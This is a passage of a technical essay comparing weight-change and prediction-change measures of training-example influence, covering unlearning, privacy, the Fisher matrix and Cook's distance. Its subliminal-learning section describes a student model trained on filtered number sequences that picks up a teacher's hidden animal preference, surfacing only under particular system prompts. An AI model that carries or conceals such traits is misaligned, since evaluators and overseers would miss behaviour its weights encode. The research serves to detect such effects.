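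$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2 - b^2) = 2a(-gb) - 2b(-ga) = 0 .$$

So $a^2 - b^2$ keeps its initial value whatever the training data are. Two runs from the same starting point, one with an example and one without, end with the same $a^2 - b^2$. If they also compute the same function, they have the same $ab$, and those two numbers determine both weights. In this model, the leave-one-out change therefore can't be only a rescaling.

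That protection fails when the runs start from different seeds, because the order and scale of the hidden units then differ. It also fails with large training steps, or with optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight separately. Even with small steps and a shared seed, the two conserved quantities and the slope for positive inputs fix only three combinations of the two-unit network's four weights, so the weights can still differ when the slope is the same.

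Even with a shared seed, SI can change when the weights are rescaled without changing the network's function. Suppose that leaving out an example changes both $a$ and $b$ by 0.1 in the single-unit network. With unit noise, SI is 0.01 nats. Rewriting both trained networks with $c = 10$ leaves their functions unchanged, but the change in $a$ shrinks to 0.01 and the change in $b$ grows to 1. SI rises fifty-fold, to about 0.5 nats, even though F-SI and the example's effect on every prediction stay the same.

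### Equal steps can have unequal effects

The single-unit network also shows why the length of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. For positive $x$, raising $a$ by some amount raises the output by that amount times $bx$, so the effect of a step in $a$ depends on the current value of $b$.

| Weights $(a, b)$ before | Weights after | Squared weight change | Change in output at positive $x$ |
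|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 1) | 0.01 | $0.1x$ |
| (0.1, 10) | (0.2, 10) | 0.01 | $x$ |
| (1, 1) | (0.1, 10) | 81.81 | 0 |

The networks in the first two rows compute the same function before the step, and the step has the same length in both. But the step changes the output ten times as much in the second network, so the prediction change is a hundred times as large.

A defender of SI can object that the problem is the choice of noise. If the smoothing covariance gave $a$ less noise when $b$ is large, SI would be larger for the second step. Harutyunyan and colleagues recommend unequal noise for a similar reason, since the filters in a real network differ in norm and in importance to the output. But a weight's effect on the output depends on the input (in the table, it is proportional to $x$), so setting the noise by that effect requires knowing which inputs the network will receive.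 The Fisher information matrix provides suitable noise levels, and it is an average over the evaluation distribution. With noise set this way, SI approximates F-SI.

### Behaviour as the thing to explain

Someone who asks why a model refused a loan or misread a scan is asking about an output, so a change in the weights matters to them only if it changes an output. In the eleven-example regression, ranking examples by weight change would mislead anyone investigating ordinary errors, because it puts example A first even when the one input that A affects is very rare.

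The drawback is that an example no longer has a single score, because the score depends on the test inputs. Two hospitals with the same model and different patients can disagree about which training records matter most, and both can be right. A company could also choose inputs that make an embarrassing example look harmless. SI doesn't require a choice of inputs, but it does require a choice of smoothing covariance. That choice is harder to discuss, because most people can say whether test inputs resemble the cases they care about, but few have a view on how much noise to add to a particular weight.

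Averaging can also hide a severe effect on a few inputs. Squaring the changes helps somewhat, since a change of 100 on one input in 10,000 then counts as much as a change of 1 on every input. That may still be too lenient for a safety question, where one could instead take the largest change over a set of inputs. In the regression, A would then score 1 however rare its input was. But the largest change also depends on which inputs are in the set, and some choice of inputs seems unavoidable. In a linear model, doubling an input doubles the change in its prediction, so the maximum over all possible inputs is infinite for any example that changes the weights.

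### "More informative" does not mean more information

The claim that prediction change is more informative sounds like a claim that predictions contain more information about the training data than the weights do. That claim would be false. Let $S$ be the training set, $W$ the trained weights and $\hat Y$ the network's predictions on a fixed set of inputs. The network computes $\hat Y$ from $W$ without consulting $S$, so once the weights are known, the predictions add nothing about the data. The mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, can be split in two ways:

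$$I(S; W, \hat Y) = I(S; W) + \underbrace{I(S; \hat Y \mid W)}_{=\,0} = I(S; \hat Y) + \underbrace{I(S; W \mid \hat Y)}_{\ge\, 0}.$$

Therefore

$$I(S; \hat Y) \le I(S; W).$$

By the data-processing inequality, anything computed from the weights contains at most as much information about the training data as the weights do. The same inequality holds for KL divergence, so a single example can't shift the distribution of predictions by more nats than it shifts the distribution of the weights that produced them.

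F-SI can still exceed SI because SI adds noise to the weights and F-SI adds it to the outputs. For example, if the model $f_w(x) = wx$ is evaluated only at $x = 10$, and removing an example changes its single weight $w$ by 1, then its prediction changes by 10. With noise of variance 1 on the weight, SI is 0.5 nats. With noise of variance 1 on the output, F-SI is 50 nats, so the predictions appear to hold a hundred times as much information as the weight.

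The discrepancy disappears when the same noisy weight produces the prediction. Let the weight noise have variance $s^2$ and the extra output noise variance $\sigma^2$. The noise that reaches the output then has variance $x^2 s^2 + \sigma^2$, and the divergence between the predictions is

$$\frac{x^2\,\Delta w^2}{2\,(x^2 s^2 + \sigma^2)} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta w^2}{2 s^2} .$$

In the example, both sides are 0.5 nats when there is no extra output noise, and adding any makes the left side smaller. F-SI has no noise on the weight, so the left side does not depend on $s^2$ and the inequality no longer applies.

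The weights hold at least as much information about the training data as the predictions do, but some of it has no bearing on what the model does. Prediction change leaves that part out, so it can be "more informative" only in the sense of being more relevant to the model's behavior. Whether this helps depends on what one wants to find out, and the rest of the argument concerns cases in which the omitted information matters.

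### Tighter bounds from less information

Learning theory has one case where discarding information clearly helps. A model's generalisation gap is its error on new data minus its error on the training data. Theorists bound this gap by how much can be inferred about the training set from the trained model, reasoning that if little can be inferred, the model can't have memorised much. In his thesis, Harutyunyan compares bounds based on the weights with bounds based on predictions. The prediction-based bounds use functional conditional mutual information (f-CMI).

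The set-up resembles a guessing game. Draw $n$ pairs of examples and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. The other member is held back for testing. After training, let $F$ be the network's predictions on all $2n$ examples. An observer who knows the pairs tries to infer the coin tosses $U$ from $F$. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

$$|\text{expected gap}| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}} \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\, I(F; U)} ,$$

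where $I(F; U)$ is the mutual information for the pairs drawn. The same bound holds with the weights in place of $F$. But deterministic training usually produces different weights for every choice of training set, so the weights reveal all the coin tosses. Each toss is worth $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{2 \ln 2} \approx 1.18$. Since the gap can't exceed 1, that says nothing. An older bound, which uses the mutual information between the weights and the whole training set, can be infinite.

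Suppose instead that the observer sees only the predicted labels, and that the network is always right about the member it trained on and right 95% of the time about the other. When it gets both right, the observer learns nothing about the coin toss. In the other 5% of pairs, the observer can tell from the single mistake how the coin landed. If the pairs behave independently, the information is $0.05 \times 0.69 \approx 0.035$ nats per pair, and the bound is about 0.26. The true gap is 0.05, so the bound is loose, but it still rules out most of the possible range.

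Harutyunyan also applies f-CMI to classifiers of limited flexibility. A linear classifier with nine input features and a constant has ten real-valued weights, which can still reveal every toss. But with two possible labels, it can label $2n$ examples in at most $(2en/10)^{10}$ ways. With 100,000 training examples, the logarithm of that number is about 109 nats, and the gap is at most 0.047.

He also tested f-CMI bounds on real networks, including a convolutional network trained with a fixed seed to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, and a large pretrained network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The thesis describes the resulting bounds as nonvacuous, meaning they limit the gap to less than its largest possible value.

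Much of the improvement comes from using labels instead of exact scores. A network's scores are real numbers that usually differ with every choice of training set, so the coin tosses could be as fully recoverable from a list of exact scores as from the weights. F-SI uses the scores and relies on noise to make small differences negligible. A bound on the gap of a whole training procedure gives premise three limited support, because information in the weights can affect the gap only through the model's predictions. However, the bound doesn't measure one example's influence.

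### Unlearned knowledge that returns

Machine unlearning tests, in a harder setting, the premise that only a network's behaviour matters. It aims to edit a trained network so that it resembles one that never saw certain examples, without retraining it. If that premise were true, an edited network that behaved like one retrained without those examples would have lost their influence.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tried several unlearning methods on image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, they made the networks forget 500 unusual images of aeroplanes. They chose unusual images because a network can usually recognise a typical aeroplane even if it wasn't trained on that image. After unlearning, several networks classified about half the forgotten images correctly, as the retrained network did.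 The researchers then briefly fine-tuned all the networks on only the remaining training data. The retrained network's accuracy on the forgotten images stayed at about 50%, while that of some unlearned networks rose to nearly 100%.

Fine-tuning on images that had not been in the original training set led to less recovery, which makes it harder to explain the recovery as ordinary learning about aeroplanes. The weights of the unlearned networks evidently still held information about the forgotten images that was not reflected in the networks' accuracy.

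A wider evaluation distribution might have shown it in these experiments. Accuracy is a coarse measurement, and two networks that classify the same half of the images correctly can still differ in their scores or on other inputs. F-SI would count those differences. *UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in image generators, also warns against inferring resistance to relearning from behaviour just after unlearning. All the unlearned generators recovered less of the forgotten class than a retrained one on a dataset of handwritten digits, but more on a dataset of faces. Each result comes from a single run.

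In other cases, no choice of evaluation inputs can distinguish two models that respond differently to training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The model is $f(x) = abx$, the input is $1$ or $-1$, and the correct output equals the input. The output is always 0 with weights $(a, b) = (0, 1)$ and also with weights $(0, 0)$. The squared loss is $\tfrac12(ab - 1)^2$, with derivatives $(ab-1)b$ for $a$ and $(ab-1)a$ for $b$. From $(0, 1)$, one gradient step of size 1 leads to $(1, 1)$, where every output is correct. From $(0, 0)$, both derivatives are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

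These two models differ in how they respond to further training. The prediction view could cover this difference by letting the measurement $m$, in the framework of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, be the model's output after a specified round of fine-tuning. The prediction change would then compare the two models' outputs after fine-tuning. This still compares the models by their behaviour, but someone has to choose the fine-tuning data and the optimiser as well as the inputs, and each evaluation requires an additional training run.

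Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between a network's weights before and after unlearning predicted its resistance to relearning. The methods least resistant to relearning had barely moved the weights. Methods designed to push the weights far from the original resisted much better. One of them only adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retained data. The most resistant networks also had the lowest test accuracy.

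But distance alone is an unreliable guide to how fast a model relearns. Suppose the model $abx$ originally had weights $(1, 1)$. The weights $(0, 10)$ and $(0, 1)$ both compute the zero function, but $(0, 10)$ is about nine times as far from the original. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent from $(0, 10)$ reaches a perfect model in one step, while from $(0, 1)$ it needs about 150 steps to get within 10% of the right answer.

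Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, make the related objection, based on experiments with language models, that a random or destructive edit can move the weights a long way and leave a model that relearns little because it no longer works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports this pattern in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Those whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little of the forgotten material, while two that had kept their general abilities regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on it.

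Chen and colleagues propose a score that depends on which weights moved. They run the model on some of the material to be forgotten and some to be retained, and record how strongly each input to a layer is active on each. A weight counts as important for forgetting if it is large and its input is more active on the first kind of material. The score is the similarity between the pattern of squared weight changes and the pattern of importance for forgetting, minus the same similarity for retaining:

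$$\cos(\mathcal{F}, \Delta W^2) - \cos(\mathcal{R}, \Delta W^2),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{R}$ hold the two kinds of importance. Across 30 unlearned models that still worked, this score had a rank correlation of $-0.78$ with how much forgotten material came back, against $-0.36$ for plain distance. Part of that advantage might come from scoring their own unlearning method, which they built on the same idea. With that method excluded, the figures were $-0.74$ and $-0.10$ over 24 models.

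These results count against premise three as a general rule, because the weights contain information about future behaviour that present behaviour may not show. They give less support to SI with equal noise in all directions, which ranks changes by distance alone. The better predictor measures a weight change by how active each weight's input is on chosen data, so it requires a choice of inputs, as F-SI does.

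### What the weights reveal to someone who holds them

Privacy raises a different problem. In *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), Golatkar, Achille and Soatto considered how much an observer can learn about supposedly forgotten data from a network's inputs and outputs, rather than from its weights. Someone with the weights can inspect them directly and also run the network on any input, so by the data-processing inequality they can learn at least as much as someone who sees only inputs and outputs.

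Rosati and colleagues analyse a sequence of training steps in which one example's effect on the weight becomes tiny but still reveals the example's label. The model's single weight $w$ starts at zero and is also its prediction, $f_w(x) = w$. One training example has a secret label $Y$, either $1$ or $-1$, and all the others have the label 0. With a step size of 0.1, the secret example moves the weight to $0.1Y$, and every later example multiplies it by 0.9. After a hundred later examples, the weight is about $0.0000027\,Y$. With noise of variance 1, F-SI is around four trillionths of a nat, yet anyone who can read the weight precisely can still recover the label from its sign.

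More inputs would not help here, because the output is the same for all of them. Switching to SI would not help either, because it has the same tiny value when the weight noise also has variance 1. The noise conceals the label. Someone studying the model's behaviour can reasonably ignore a change of a few millionths, but a privacy auditor can't assume that an attacker will, and so needs a much smaller noise level.

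Sometimes a training example leaves a trace in the weights that doesn't show up in the predictions. In the first layer of a network, an example's gradient for the weights leading into a hidden unit is a multiple of the example's input, so a training step on a photograph can add a scaled copy of that photograph to those weights. If a later step pushes the unit's bias so low that the ReLU outputs zero for every valid input, the unit stops affecting predictions and stops receiving gradients. Without weight decay, its incoming weights then stay unchanged, and no evaluation distribution over valid inputs would reveal the copy. A privacy analysis of a model whose weights are public therefore has to include the weights.

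### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, training changes a model's behaviour on inputs that seem unrelated to the training data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a language model, the "teacher", to love a certain animal and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything except numbers and separators, then train a second model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining replies without the instruction. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the teacher's.

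Here the influence comes from a group of examples, but the leave-one-out definitions still apply if we remove the whole group. An evaluation distribution of number sequences, the obvious choice for such data, would not reveal the new preference at all. A wider distribution that includes questions about animals could reveal it, whereas no distribution could reveal a difference between the two models that agree on every input.

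Even then, the details of the inputs matter. Nief and colleagues trained one student with the default system prompt of Qwen, the model family they used. It mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt and 12.9% under an empty one. Another student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and 0.9% under the Qwen prompt. An evaluator who asked the right question, but under a different system prompt from the one used in training, would have found little or nothing.

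The effect is also sensitive to how the students are trained. The students learned through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can use. The preference for wolves was strongest at moderate ranks and faded at very low or very high ranks. Training all the weights removed the effect. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in models they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. That service's training method is not public, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation holds there.

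Averaging makes such an effect easy to overlook. If only one prompt in a thousand both asks about animals and has the right system prompt, the average prediction change is a thousandth of what it is on those prompts alone. Widening the evaluation distribution to include the affected inputs also adds unaffected ones, which lower the average. The practical remedy is to report the prediction change separately for different kinds of input, but someone still has to think of the relevant kind.

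SI would not identify the preference either. It would show that the number sequences had moved the weights, as any training data would, but not that the movement had anything to do with wolves. The weights can still narrow the search. Nief and colleagues split the learned correction into independent directions and found that, at ranks below 64, the leading direction alone reproduced most of the effect. Switching the correction on only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the system prompt also reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles, the two animals they tested. An investigator who started from the weights would still have to run the model to learn what that direction does, but would have a much better idea of which prompts to try.

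## How the Fisher information matrix converts weight change into prediction change

How much a weight change affects a network's predictions depends on the change's direction as well as its length. The Fisher information matrix, $F$, has one row and one column for each weight and measures how strongly a small step in any direction changes the predictions. For a small weight change $\Delta w$, $\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w$ approximates the prediction change.

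### From weights to outputs

If removing an example changes the weights by $\Delta w$, the output at $x$ changes by about $J(x)\,\Delta w$. The squared length of that change is

$$\|J(x)\,\Delta w\|^2 = \Delta w^\top J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta w .$$

The weight change is the same for every input, so averaging over the evaluation distribution affects only the matrix in the middle:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\|f_{w_{-i}}(x) - f_w(x)\|^2 \approx \Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big].$$

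Dividing by $2\sigma^2$ gives the approximation that Harutyunyan and colleagues derive for F-SI:

$$\text{F-SI}_\sigma(z_i) \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w .$$

It is exact when the outputs are linear in the weights, as they are in a linearised network.

The eleven-example regression is linear too. Its Jacobian is the row $(1,0)$ at the input $(1,0)$ and the row $(0,1)$ at the input $(0,1)$. If a fraction $\rho$ of the evaluation inputs are $(0,1)$, then

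$$F = (1-\rho)\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \rho\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1-\rho&0\\0&\rho\end{pmatrix}.$$

Removing example A changes the weights by $(0,-1)$, so $\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w = \rho$. Removing example B changes them by $(-0.1, 0)$, so $\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w = 0.01(1-\rho)$. These values match the earlier prediction changes. Neither weight change depends on $\rho$, so the evaluation distribution affects the result only through $F$, and the same trained network has a different $F$ for each population of inputs.

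Someone who has trained both networks can compare their outputs directly. $F$ is useful when $\Delta w$ is only an estimate, or when we want to know which weight directions matter for predictions in general.

### When the outputs are probabilities

A classifier or language model assigns a probability $p_w(y \mid x)$ to each possible label or next word $y$. The general definition of the Fisher information matrix covers this case:

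$$F = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s_y s_y^\top\big], \qquad s_y = \nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x).$$

The inner average runs over labels drawn from the network's own predictions and not over labels from the data.

To see why this matrix measures prediction change, fix one input and expand the logarithm of the new probabilities to second order in $\Delta w$. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is then

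$$\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,p_{w+\Delta w}) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}[s_y]^\top \Delta w - \tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2 \log p_w(y)\big]\,\Delta w .$$

The first term is zero. Since $s_y = \nabla p_w(y)/p_w(y)$, its average is the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, and that sum is always 1. For the second term, differentiating $s_y$ gives

$$\nabla^2 \log p_w(y) = \frac{\nabla^2 p_w(y)}{p_w(y)} - s_y s_y^\top .$$

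The first part averages to zero for the same reason as before, which leaves minus the average of $s_y s_y^\top$. Averaging over inputs as well,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,p_{w+\Delta w}) \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w .$$

Martens (2014) notes in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that the error consists of terms of third order and above, and that swapping the two distributions gives the same second-order term. The KL divergence is therefore approximately symmetric for small changes.

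By the chain rule, this $F$ also has the Jacobian on the outside:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top F_{\text{out}}(x)\,J(x)\big],$$

where $F_{\text{out}}$ is the small $k \times k$ Fisher matrix for the network's outputs. If the prediction is a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ around the output, $F_{\text{out}}$ is the identity matrix divided by $\sigma^2$, and the earlier formula for F-SI follows.

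Most classifiers instead turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_c = e^{f_c}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. The derivative of $\log p_c$ with respect to the scores is 1 for label $c$ and 0 for the others, minus the vector of probabilities $p$. Averaging its outer product gives

$$F_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top .$$

If $\delta = J(x)\,\Delta w$ is the change in the scores, then

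$$\delta^\top F_{\text{out}}\,\delta = \sum_c p_c\,\delta_c^2 - \Big(\sum_c p_c\,\delta_c\Big)^2,$$

which is the variance of the score changes when each label counts in proportion to its probability. Raising every score by the same amount gives zero, as it should, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

The effect of a change in the scores also depends on the label probabilities. With two labels, the expression reduces to $p(1-p)$ times the squared change in the gap between the scores. If the gap changes by 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.00125 nats when both labels have probability 0.5, and about 0.00005 nats when one has probability 0.99. F-SI with Gaussian noise on the scores weights the two changes equally. A training example that mostly shifts confident predictions can therefore rank high by F-SI on the scores and low by the KL divergence between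 label probabilities.

For a model with eight billion weights, $F$ would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Jukić and Titov call $F$ infeasible to form or invert at the scale of large language models in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026). But multiplying $F$ by a given vector does not require the whole matrix. Martens describes multiplying the vector by $J$ in a forward pass, then by the small matrix $F_{\text{out}}$, and then by $J^\top$ in a backward pass.

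### Eigenvectors and null directions

$F$ is symmetric, and $\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w$ is never negative. It therefore has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$ of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_j \ge 0$. Writing the weight change as $\Delta w = \sum_j c_j v_j$ gives

$$\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w = \sum_j \lambda_j\,c_j^2, \qquad \|\Delta w\|^2 = \sum_j c_j^2 .$$

The two sums differ only in the eigenvalues. A step along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue changes the predictions a lot. If the eigenvalue is zero, the eigenvector is a null direction, and a step along it leaves every prediction on the evaluation distribution unchanged to first order.

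The single-unit network $a\,\mathrm{relu}(bx)$ has one null direction. For positive inputs and weights its Jacobian is $(bx, ax)$. At the weights $(1,1)$,

$$F = \mathbb{E}[x^2]\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvector along $(1,1)$ has eigenvalue $2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$. The one along $(1,-1)$ has eigenvalue zero, because raising $a$ while lowering $b$ by the same small amount is, to first order, a rescaling that leaves the function unchanged. At the equivalent weights $(0.1, 10)$, the non-zero eigenvalue is about $100\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ and its eigenvector points almost entirely along $a$. This is why the squared change in predictions from a step of 0.1 in $a$ was a hundred times larger there.

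When $F$ is estimated from a sample, the estimate has many null directions if the network is large. Each input contributes at most $k$ independent rows to the Jacobian, one per output, so $m$ inputs give at most $mk$ non-zero eigenvalues. For example, a thousand images and ten outputs give at most 10,000 non-zero eigenvalues, even if the network has ten million weights. Some directions may be null only because the sample is small, and a step along one of them could still change the prediction for an image outside the sample.

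### Changing the coordinates

The rent model from the introduction predicts a price from floor area, with a weight in euros per square metre. Suppose its owner switches to square feet. A square metre is about 10.8 square feet, so the weight and any change in it become 10.8 times smaller, and the squared weight change becomes about 116 times smaller. The predicted rents stay the same. The area values are now 10.8 times as large, so the corresponding entry of $F$ is about 116 times as large, and $\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w$ does not change.

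The same cancellation happens for any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Write the weights as a function of new coordinates $u$, and let $T$ be the matrix of derivatives of $w$ with respect to $u$. A small change satisfies $\Delta w \approx T\,\Delta u$. By the chain rule the Jacobian with respect to $u$ is $JT$, so the Fisher matrix becomes $F_u = T^\top F\,T$, and

$$\Delta u^\top F_u\,\Delta u = \Delta u^\top T^\top F\,T\,\Delta u \approx \Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w .$$

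The Euclidean length contains no matrix to cancel $T$, so $\|\Delta u\|$ and $\|\Delta w\|$ generally differ. The Fisher lengths are exactly equal under a linear change of coordinates, such as a change of units, but under a nonlinear one they are equal only for small weight changes.

*First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) cites a result by Čencov that the Fisher matrix is, in some sense, the only matrix with this kind of invariance. This result applies to distances that depend only on the probability distributions. Other matrices can be invariant if they may also depend on the observed labels. For example, Martens shows that a matrix built from the gradients of the training examples is invariant, although it can be a poor measure of prediction change.

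### The Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher

Three other $d \times d$ matrices often appear in place of $F$ in the research literature. For the squared loss, with residuals $r_{ij} = f_j(x_i) - y_{ij}$, the Hessian of the mean training loss is

$$H = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i J(x_i)^\top J(x_i)}_{G} \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}\,\nabla^2 f_j(x_i).$$

The first part, $G$, is the Gauss–Newton matrix, and it equals $F$ when the training inputs are the evaluation distribution. The same is true for softmax outputs with the usual cross-entropy loss (the negative log of the probability of the correct label), if we treat the softmax as part of the loss rather than the network. Martens proves the equality for a family of probability models that includes both cases.

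The second part of the Hessian is zero if the outputs are linear in the weights or if the model fits every training example perfectly. Otherwise its size depends on the residuals and on the curvature of the network's outputs. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the gap between the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix by the product of the residuals' size and this curvature.

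Martens also claims that the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix coincide for ReLU networks wherever the Hessian exists, because a ReLU has no curvature away from zero. The single-unit network is a counterexample. For positive inputs its output is $abx$, and the derivative of this output with respect to both $a$ and $b$ is $x$, which is not zero. With the weights $(1,1)$ and a single training example that has input 1 and label 0,

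$$G = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $H$ are 3 and $-1$, so the loss curves downward in one direction, whereas $G$ never has a negative eigenvalue.

The "empirical Fisher" replaces labels drawn from the model with the observed labels:

$$\hat F = \frac1n\sum_i g_i\,g_i^\top .$$

It is cheap, because training computes the gradients $g_i$ anyway. Despite the name, it is not an estimate of $F$ from a sample, as Kunstner and colleagues point out, because the observed labels do not come from the model's predictions. For a single output and the squared loss, $g_i$ is the residual times the Jacobian, so

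$$\hat F = \frac1n\sum_i r_i^2\,J(x_i)^\top J(x_i).$$

Each input therefore counts in proportion to its squared error. If the labels scatter around the model's predictions with variance 1, the squared errors average 1 and $\hat F$ approaches $F$ as the dataset grows. If the model fits the data perfectly, $\hat F$ is zero. Many statisticians, however, use "empirical Fisher" for the true $F$ computed on the training inputs.

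All four matrices are diagonal in the eleven-example regression. The trained weights are $(0.1, 1)$, and we assume in the table that one evaluation input in 10,000 is $(0,1)$.

| Matrix | Inputs | Labels | Entry for $w_1$ | Entry for $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Evaluation | Drawn from the model | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Gauss–Newton | Training | Not used | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Hessian | Training | Observed | 0.909 | 0.091 |
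| Empirical Fisher | Training | Observed | 0.082 | 0 |

The Hessian equals the Gauss–Newton matrix because the model is linear. Both count changes in $w_2$ far more heavily than $F$ does, since the input $(0,1)$ is much more common in training than in deployment. The empirical Fisher has a zero for $w_2$ because the model fits example A perfectly. Anyone who used it in place of $F$ would conclude that $w_2$ has no effect on predictions, but changing $w_2$ changes the prediction for $(0,1)$ by the same amount.

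### Inserting the influence function

The influence function estimates the weight change as $\Delta w \approx \frac1n H^{-1}g_i$. Substituting this into the formula for F-SI with $\sigma = 1$ gives an estimate that needs no retraining:

$$\text{F-SI}_1(z_i) \approx \frac{1}{2n^2}\,g_i^\top H^{-1} F\,H^{-1} g_i .$$

The Hessian depends on the training data, and $F$ on the inputs of interest. If $H = F$, one inverse cancels and

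$$\text{F-SI}_1(z_i) \approx \frac{1}{2n^2}\,g_i^\top F^{-1} g_i .$$

The quantity $g_i^\top F^{-1}g_i$ is the self-influence of the example. When $H = F$, dividing it by $n$ gives the estimated rise in the example's own loss if training leaves it out, which is found by using the example as its own test point in Koh and Liang's score. The example's estimated effect on its own loss is then $2n$ times its estimated effect on predictions in general, so the two rank the training set identically. This is surprising because the effect on loss concerns a single labelled example, while the effect on predictions concerns a whole distribution of inputs without labels.

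*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) derives self-influence differently. If the weights change by $\Delta w$, the log-probability of a label $y$ changes by about $s_y^\top \Delta w$. Squaring this change and averaging over labels drawn from the model gives $\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w$ again. To explain one prediction, *RelatIF* uses the square root of self-influence to discount training examples that affect the whole model.

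The cancellation requires that the evaluation inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs and that the Hessian equal the Gauss–Newton matrix. A perfect fit satisfies the second condition, but with the squared loss it also makes every gradient $g_i$ zero, so the estimate is zero for every example. The formula is more useful for models that are linear or nearly linear in their weights and still make some errors.

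Even in a linear model, the estimate can miss the most influential example. In the eleven-example regression, B has the gradient $(-0.9, 0)$, so the estimated change in $w_1$ is $-0.09$, while the actual change is $-0.1$. But the model fits A exactly, so the estimated F-SI of A is zero. Its actual F-SI on the training distribution is 0.045 nats, ten times that of B.

### Cook's distance

For linear regression there is an exact formula for the leave-one-out change, and it explains both errors. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs $x_i^\top$, let $e_i = y_i - x_i^\top w$ be the error on example $i$, and let

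$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i .$$

This number, the example's leverage $h_i$, lies between 0 and 1. Raising the label $y_i$ by 1 and refitting raises the prediction at $x_i$ by $h_i$.

Now replace $y_i$ with whatever the model trained without the example would predict at $x_i$. That model fits the altered example perfectly, so adding the altered example would not move its weights. Refitting the full dataset with the altered label therefore gives exactly $w_{-i}$. The label has fallen by $e_{-i} = y_i - x_i^\top w_{-i}$, the error of the model that never saw the example. Least-squares weights are linear in the labels, so

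$$\Delta w = -(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,e_{-i} .$$

The prediction at $x_i$ has fallen by $h_i\,e_{-i}$, so $e_{-i} = e_i + h_i\,e_{-i}$, and solving for $e_{-i}$ gives

$$\Delta w = -\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Without its denominator, this formula is the influence-function estimate. B has a leverage of 0.1, so the formula gives $-0.09/0.9 = -0.1$. In the model that predicted the mean of five numbers, each number has a leverage of 0.2, so dividing by 0.8 corrects the estimated change from $-1$ to $-1.25$. Example A has a leverage of 1 and an error of 0 because the other examples do not determine $w_2$, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

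In 1977 the statistician R. Dennis Cook proposed a measure of influence that is both a weight change and a prediction change. With $d$ weights and an estimated noise variance $s^2$, Cook's distance is

$$D_i = \frac{\Delta w^\top X^\top X\,\Delta w}{d\,s^2} = \frac{1}{d\,s^2}\sum_{j=1}^n \big(x_j^\top w_{-i} - x_j^\top w\big)^2 .$$

The first expression is the squared weight change, rescaled by $X^\top X$. The second is the sum of the squared changes in the fitted values. They are equal because $X^\top X$ is $n$ times the Fisher matrix on the training inputs. It follows that

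$$D_i = \frac{2n}{d}\,\text{F-SI}_s(z_i),$$

with the training inputs as the evaluation distribution and the estimated noise level $s$ as $\sigma$. For the number 10 among the values 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, $s^2$ is 9 and F-SI is $1.25^2/18 \approx 0.087$ nats, so Cook's distance is about 0.87.

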